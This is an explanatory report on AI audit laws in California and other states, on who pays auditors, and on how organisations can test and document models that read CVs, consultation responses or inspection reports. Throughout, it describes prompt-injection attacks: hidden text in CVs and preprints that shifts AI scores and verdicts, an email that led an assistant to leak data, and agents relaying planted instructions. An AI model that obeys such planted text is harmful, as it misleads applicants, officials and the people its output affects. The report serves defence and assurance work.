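In September 2026, California enacted AB 1405, which regulates who may carry out an AI audit, and SB 813, which lets the state give some auditors a higher official status. Neither law requires anyone to be audited. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law.

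This definition determines whether the laws cover input handling. If no California law requires an employer to control for hidden text in CVs, a test of how often hidden text works is not a covered audit. The employer can still commission one, but the state's rules on independence and reporting wouldn't apply to it. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, a separate California law, SB 1119, requires independent audits of companion chatbots, but those audits are for children's safety.

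Some of AB 1405's rules would be useful well beyond the audits it covers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors must describe the limitations of each audit and keep their documentation for at least ten years. If the rule on limitations applied to the CV scorer, the audit report might have to state that the auditor used only published attacks or never examined the text-extraction program, which would be more informative to the recruiter than the certificate.

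OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they create a Californian regime while national and international standards are still developing. This objection is reasonable for input handling in particular, since a state can register auditors long before anyone agrees on what they should measure. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. But accountants have settled rules for comparing a company's books with its bank statements, and no such rules exist for deciding how many manipulated scores are too many.

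### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defends outside audits by saying that industry can't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Critics reply that outside audits are only a partial improvement if developers hire the auditors. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that if developers select and pay the organisations that certify them, those organisations have a financial reason to be lenient.

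California's AB 1405 addresses some of this. It bars an auditor from having an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, evaluating its own earlier work, or assigning anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. These rules are stricter than AIUC-1's arrangements, under which AIUC helps a company close its gaps and then tests whether the result is good enough. That looks a lot like evaluating its own work, but AB 1405 probably doesn't apply, because AIUC-1 is a private standard and not a state law.

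Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the most important question about the scheme. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that depends on it. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

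The auditors add some independence, but not to the attack tests, which matter most for hostile input. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, AIUC runs those tests and BSI audits only the operational controls. Auditors also need AIUC's permission to work, which limits their independence. Sensiba, an accounting firm, has only provisional accreditation until it completes an audit under observation, a sensible check on competence.

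AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents cause losses. This is a better argument than most certifiers can offer, but it applies only to losses that lead to a claim. If a hidden line in an application gets the wrong applicant an interview, the recruiter probably never finds out and nobody makes a claim. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy for ElevenLabs, a maker of voice agents, covers data leaks and financial losses from false statements by the agent. Traditional insurers also back the policy, so AIUC may not bear the whole loss.

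LawAI would go further and require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. That should work reasonably well for a leak like the one EchoLeak made possible, if the victim discovers it. For biased scores and summaries, the proposal has the same weakness as AIUC's argument, because an insurer has little reason to test for harm it never has to pay for.

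### What the auditor can examine

An independent auditor can still miss the problem if the company gives it the wrong access. To test the CV scorer, an auditor needs to submit files through the same form as the applicants, see the text that reaches the model, and try many versions of the same CV. Chatting with the underlying model isn't enough, because that bypasses the extraction program, where hidden text usually gets in. The auditor also needs to know the model version so that people can tell when the result is out of date.

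The state laws mostly deal with access to developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois law sets requirements for auditors' access. California's governor has gone further and asked for advice on placing auditors permanently inside the leading AI companies, with recommendations due by 16 November 2026. Auditors there could examine a model's training and unreleased versions. They would not see the recruiter's form or the power company's filters, which only those organisations can show them.

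Deployers could arrange this access through their contracts. A supplier may reasonably object that repeated attacks cost money or reveal how its defences work. An agreed budget and a confidential report would largely address these concerns.

### Whether an audit helps in court

A company may want a certificate partly for protection in lawsuits. LawAI describes a version of SB 813 that would have shielded certified developers from some claims. The signed law offers weaker protection. If a company's AI model causes harm, having had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and Mondaq notes that the exact meaning is unclear. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which certification would also help companies in court without fully protecting them.

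The weaker version makes more sense for hostile input. Suppose the maker of the CV scorer passes an audit of its internal controls, and a rejected applicant later shows that hidden text decided the shortlist. The audit is some evidence that the company was careful, but it didn't test whether hidden text could change the scores. Under a full shield, the company could still use the audit as a complete defence against the applicant's claim.

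Colorado has dropped a planned legal defence for companies that followed ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework and also found and fixed their own violations, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The replacement law applies to consequential decisions from January 2027, although a court order has delayed enforcement. A person can ask for human review of an adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced, to the extent that review is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must not defer to the system's output.

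The option to request a review could help an honest applicant more than any of the certificates, because somebody would have to read the CV again. It is less likely to expose an applicant who planted text in the CV, since a person who got the interview has no reason to request a review.

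## What an organisation should show before relying on a model's reading

Certificates and audits rarely cover how a model handles hidden text in a CV, so an organisation that deploys a model needs its own evidence. How much it needs depends on the use. Labelling old party manifestos for a study requires far less evidence than reading inspection reports for a power company.

### Comparing the cases

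| Use | Who can write into the input | Judgement or action | How a person could notice an error | Can the organisation undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling texts for a study | Usually nobody who wants to mislead the model | Judgement | By labelling a sample | Yes, by repeating the analysis |
| Reviewing a manuscript | The author | Judgement | By reading the paper | Yes, if someone asks for a new review |
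| Scoring CVs | The applicant | Judgement | By assessing the CV afresh | Until someone gets the job |
| Summarising public submissions | Anyone | Judgement | By reading the responses | Until the government decides |
| Answering questions from email and files | Anyone who can send an email | Both | Hardly at all, if the assistant hides it | Not once data has left |
| Turning reports into work orders | Contractors and suppliers | A judgement that leads to action | By measuring again | Until the equipment fails |
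| Approving commands on a power grid | Anyone who can falsify readings or notes | Action | By checking independent meters | Often not |

Organisations probably overestimate how often a person would notice that an AI assistant had been manipulated. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly manipulated. In one task, participants chose the best candidate from a set of CVs containing a hidden instruction. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered yes or unsure. Only 2.7% of participants correctly described the attack.

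An alert that interrupted people when the assistant's output was suspicious raised the first figure to 25%. A real alert would do worse whenever the software failed to recognise the output as suspicious, as it might with a CV score of 9, which looks normal. Participants with advanced technical skills did no better than the others. The participants were online workers doing a 40-minute task, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee may check more carefully. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes, so the effect of the alert is uncertain.

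Researchers can usually re-check a result because they still have the texts, and another team can label them again with a different model or by hand. Their main duty is therefore to keep the texts, prompts and human labels. Mistakes in peer review are less likely to be corrected because few people look again at a rejected paper.

A ministry has to justify its decision to the people affected. It can't easily repeat a consultation after a law has passed, and even a sensible decision can be challenged if officials can't show how they considered the responses. The ministry's records therefore matter about as much as the model's accuracy.

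A power company may not have time to re-check or explain a model's reading of a report before a pump breaks. So it has to assume that the model will sometimes misread a report, and make sure the plant stays safe when that happens.

### Knowing what the model reads

A deployer should list every source of text that can reach the prompt, along with who can write to each source and how far to trust it. Users may not know what these sources are. In EchoLeak, an employee asking about a project had no reason to think that a stranger's email would become part of the prompt. The list should include attachments, search results and the output of other AI systems. A transcript or summary of untrusted text should also be listed as untrusted. CISA and the other agencies also recommend an inventory of AI components and of anything that relies on them. A power company could use it to see that its repair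 schedule depends partly on what contractors write.

The deployer also needs proof that the model and the human see the same document. The hidden lines in the arXiv preprints were readable by a model but not visible to a human reader. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that planted text strongly influenced every AI reviewing system it tested. One system could still detect the text, partly because it gave Claude each PDF as both an image and extracted text, and the planted passage appeared only in the extracted text.

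Sending the model both versions is a useful precaution, but a model can detect hidden text and still be influenced by it. In Tomazini and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek reported most of the hidden lines and still changed nearly all its verdicts. A separate program such as Murray's should compare the two versions before the model gets the file. The recruiter could test that program on 200 CVs with text hidden in different ways and show how many it caught.

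### Testing the system in use

Baumann and colleagues' social science experiments show why organisations should test more than one wording of a prompt. A ministry could write five reasonable versions of its prompt, run each on the same 1,000 responses and report how often the main themes change. It should also run one version several times, because some of the variation may be random.

Adaptive tests need a realistic number of attempts. An applicant submits only one CV per vacancy but can practise attacks first, as participants in Gray Swan's competition did. If the model is publicly available, the recruiter should let testers practise too, and report how often their finished attacks work. The testers should also submit their attacks through the applicants' upload form.

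The deployer has to repeat these tests after each model change. In the simulated nuclear control room, added safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on one model but not on another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers may update a model without notice. A contract should therefore require notice or let the deployer stay on a numbered version until the new tests are complete.

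Not every use needs all of this. A researcher labelling manifestos from the 1980s can skip the adaptive attacks, since nobody wrote those manifestos to manipulate a language model, but the tests with varied wording are still essential.

### Limiting damage and reconstructing decisions

EchoLeak also shows why tools need limits. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who manipulates the model can do the worst that its tools allow. For each tool, the deployer should be able to name that worst outcome and the conventional control that prevents it. CaMeL is a good control for actions, but a system that scores CVs needs other protection.

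An organisation should keep logs detailed enough for someone to reconstruct a decision months later. For a consultation, the logs should record every step from the original response to the officials' corrections. If a patient asks why the minister never addressed the closure of rural clinics, officials can find out whether nobody raised it, the model left it out or a reviewer deleted it. For agents, David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker may need several attempts to succeed.

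### Accepting the remaining risk, or doing without a model

Some risk will remain after all this, and a named person with the authority to stop the project should accept it in writing. DSIT's published list of risks for Consult doesn't mention prompt injection, so an outsider can't tell from it who has accepted that risk or on what evidence. For the CV scorer, the statement might read: "In a week of testing, two specialists raised a CV's score by more than a point in 60 of 300 attempts. A person will therefore read every shortlisted CV. We accept that some good candidates may still lose their place on the shortlist." Writing this down is useful because a head of recruitment might refuse to sign it.

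The organisation also needs a rule for when not to use a model. The maintenance example suggests that staff should read a document themselves if an outsider wrote it, nothing else can confirm it and a mistake could cause irreversible harm. This would cover the inspector's report on a pipe without a sensor. Under CISA's guidance, the organisation would first ask whether an established technology could do the job. For example, a plant with a reliable vibration alarm doesn't need a language model to identify a vibrating pump from a report.

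### How an assurance case works

An assurance case connects these pieces of evidence to the decision they are meant to support. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

An assurance case starts with a claim, which is a statement that can be true or false, such as "hidden text rarely changes a CV's score". The evidence might be 300 test CVs on which hidden text had no effect. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, for example that specialists wrote the hidden text to attack this particular scorer. A doubt is a reason the claim might still be wrong, for example that the supplier has updated the model since the test. Specialists call doubts "defeaters", and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated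 Defeaters* (2026) describes a method of building confidence by eliminating them one by one.

Safety cases often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case for going straight from test evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. To avoid this, they want work on the safety case to start with the system's development and continue until its retirement. A deployer should likewise start before buying, while it can still choose a different design or reject the system.

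Lee, Zhu and colleagues provide a worked example similar to a public consultation. In a government pilot, GPT-4o replaces one of the two people who score suppliers' bids for a contract. They claim that this arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic bids, the person and the model were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. Both figures are below the 5% limit, and they conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

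The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Suppliers write the bids and want to win the contract, so they have a reason to plant text that manipulates the model, but the case includes no test for this. Agreement on honest bids can't replace such a test. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) compared automatic ways of scoring texts and found that language models agreed best with human ratings but did very badly when the researchers manipulated the texts. A government that chose the method with the highest agreement could therefore choose one that is easy to manipulate.

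### A short case for a consultation tool

Suppose a ministry wants to use a tool like Consult to summarise 50,000 responses. Its main claim might be that the summary includes every main argument, and that nobody can manipulate the model to hide or exaggerate other people's arguments. That claim depends on several smaller ones.

| Claim | Best evidence | Main doubt | Does the evidence support it? |
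|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets the text that officials see | Consult leaves typed answers unchanged | Attachments, invisible characters | Mostly, for typed answers |
| It labels honest responses about as well as people do | F1 of 0.76 in the Scottish consultation, and 0.79 and 0.82 in the water review | Reviewers saw the tool's labels first | Partly |
| Rewording the prompt doesn't change the main themes | Studies of other labelling tasks, which found large effects | Themes may be more or less stable than labels | No |
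| Planted instructions can't hide other people's arguments | The Spanish experiment on aid applications | It used a different task and different models | No |
| Campaigns don't distort the counts | The water commission identified known campaigns | Someone may have used a model to reword the copies | Only for campaigns that officials recognise |
| Planted text can't send data out | The model has no tools | The dashboard might load outside images, as Copilot did | Yes, once an engineer has checked the dashboard |
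| Officials can trace each count to the responses | Consult links themes to responses | A theme that the model missed has no link | Yes, for the themes on the list |
| The results apply to the current model | Evaluations of an earlier version | The supplier may have changed the model | Not until the ministry repeats the tests |

The ministry therefore can't yet make its main claim. The most serious gap is in the evidence for the claim about planted instructions, which the ministry could test on an old consultation whose themes officials already know. Specialists would spend a week writing responses designed to make the model leave one theme off its list, and the ministry would compare the resulting lists with those from several runs without planted text.

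The test should cover the whole process. One planted response is unlikely to remove a theme that appears in hundreds of batches, but the model could copy the planted instruction into its description of a theme, which then goes into the prompt that merges all the lists. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw something similar when one agent passed a planted instruction to another.

Meanwhile, the ministry could make a narrower claim, that the tool estimates how often people mention themes that officials have identified by reading responses themselves. Officials would first read 300 responses chosen at random, which gives them about a 95% chance of seeing any given argument that 1% of respondents make. A planted instruction could still change some labels, but it couldn't remove a theme from the officials' list. The person who signs the government's reply would accept the remaining risk of missing rarer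 arguments. If a single technical objection could make the proposal unlawful, that risk is too high and someone should read every response.

### Whether it costs more than it saves

For large consultations, this testing and checking would probably cost no more than the human work it replaces. Incubator for AI once estimated that Britain spent £20 million a year analysing around 500 consultations, or £40,000 each on average.

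Using a model to read a large consultation, including checks and tests, might cost just under £3,000, based on partly invented figures. Running the model costs £240 and checking its output takes 22 hours, both as in the water review. Reading the random sample, at two minutes per response, takes another ten hours. At £50 an hour, the staff time costs £1,600. If a central team spends £100,000 a year on adaptive tests and shares them among 100 consultations, that adds £1,000 to the cost of each. Even if the tests cost ten times as much, the total would be about £12,000.

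Officials can save time with a model and still read every comment. *AI-Driven Summarisation for Local Plan Consultations*, a case study from planners in Greater Cambridge, reports that a model took 16 minutes to summarise comments that had taken officers 18.5 hours. Officers there still read every comment, and the case study puts the time saving at over 60%. The planners were assessing their own project, but the result suggests that much of the work is writing summaries. An officer who has read the comments is also far more likely to notice if the summary leaves one out.

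The objection is right about small jobs. A council with 200 responses can read them all in less than seven hours, so it has little reason to pay for tests. The objection also holds where staff would have to check every detail against the original anyway, as with a single inspection report. In both cases, the organisation should do the reading itself. Skipping the checks would make the model look cheaper, but it would be unfair to compare the cost of unchecked output with the cost of careful human reading.

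### Whether people would do any better

A harder objection is that people can be manipulated too, and nobody asks them to pass such tests. DSIT describes many parts of the existing consultation process as prone to human error. Think Digital Partners' *government built ai consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports a government figure that Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Such comparisons can make the tool look better than it is if analysts start from its suggestions, but the disagreement between people is real.

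Few studies expose people and models to the same manipulation. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) explains that figures from separate studies aren't directly comparable because the designs, interfaces and scenarios differ. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) avoided this problem by giving people and models the same tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box for expensive delivery.

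| Tasks | People manipulated | AI agents manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| 600 artificial tasks, all designs | 31% | 60–79% |
| False or misleading signs of popularity | 18% | 60–94% |
| Extras added without asking | 55% | 50–86% |
| 100 tasks from real websites | 33% | 55–71% |

People did much better than the agents overall, though far from perfectly, and the best agent was slightly better than people at avoiding unwanted extras. The six agents used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do better, but Cuvin and colleagues found that more capable models were more susceptible to these designs.

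*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested whether four superficial cues that bias language models, including appeals to authority and to majority opinion, also affect people. Three graduate students compared answers with and without the cues, and their average ratings moved by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence about how a tired official would judge a response after reading hundreds of others, because the students saw both versions together and could easily disregard the difference. Neither study tested CVs, consultation responses or inspection reports.

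Human readers already face standards. Governments usually have two people score a bid independently and settle any disagreement, journals ask several reviewers to assess a paper, and English courts expect officials to consider consultation responses conscientiously. These safeguards rely on people making different mistakes, whereas two copies of the same model may both obey the same instruction hidden in a document.

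It is fair to judge a model's ordinary errors by the human standard. If two careful officials disagree about a quarter of the labels, a ministry shouldn't require a model to agree with one of them every time. An invented degree or a false pump reading can fool a person too, so the organisation should check such facts whether a person or a model reads the document. The additional tests are for weaknesses that human readers largely don't share, such as following instructions in text that is invisible to people.

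In most of these uses, a person still makes the decision after reading the model's output, so the organisation has to deal with that person's errors as well as the model's. Most participants in *Are You Sure?* noticed nothing wrong.
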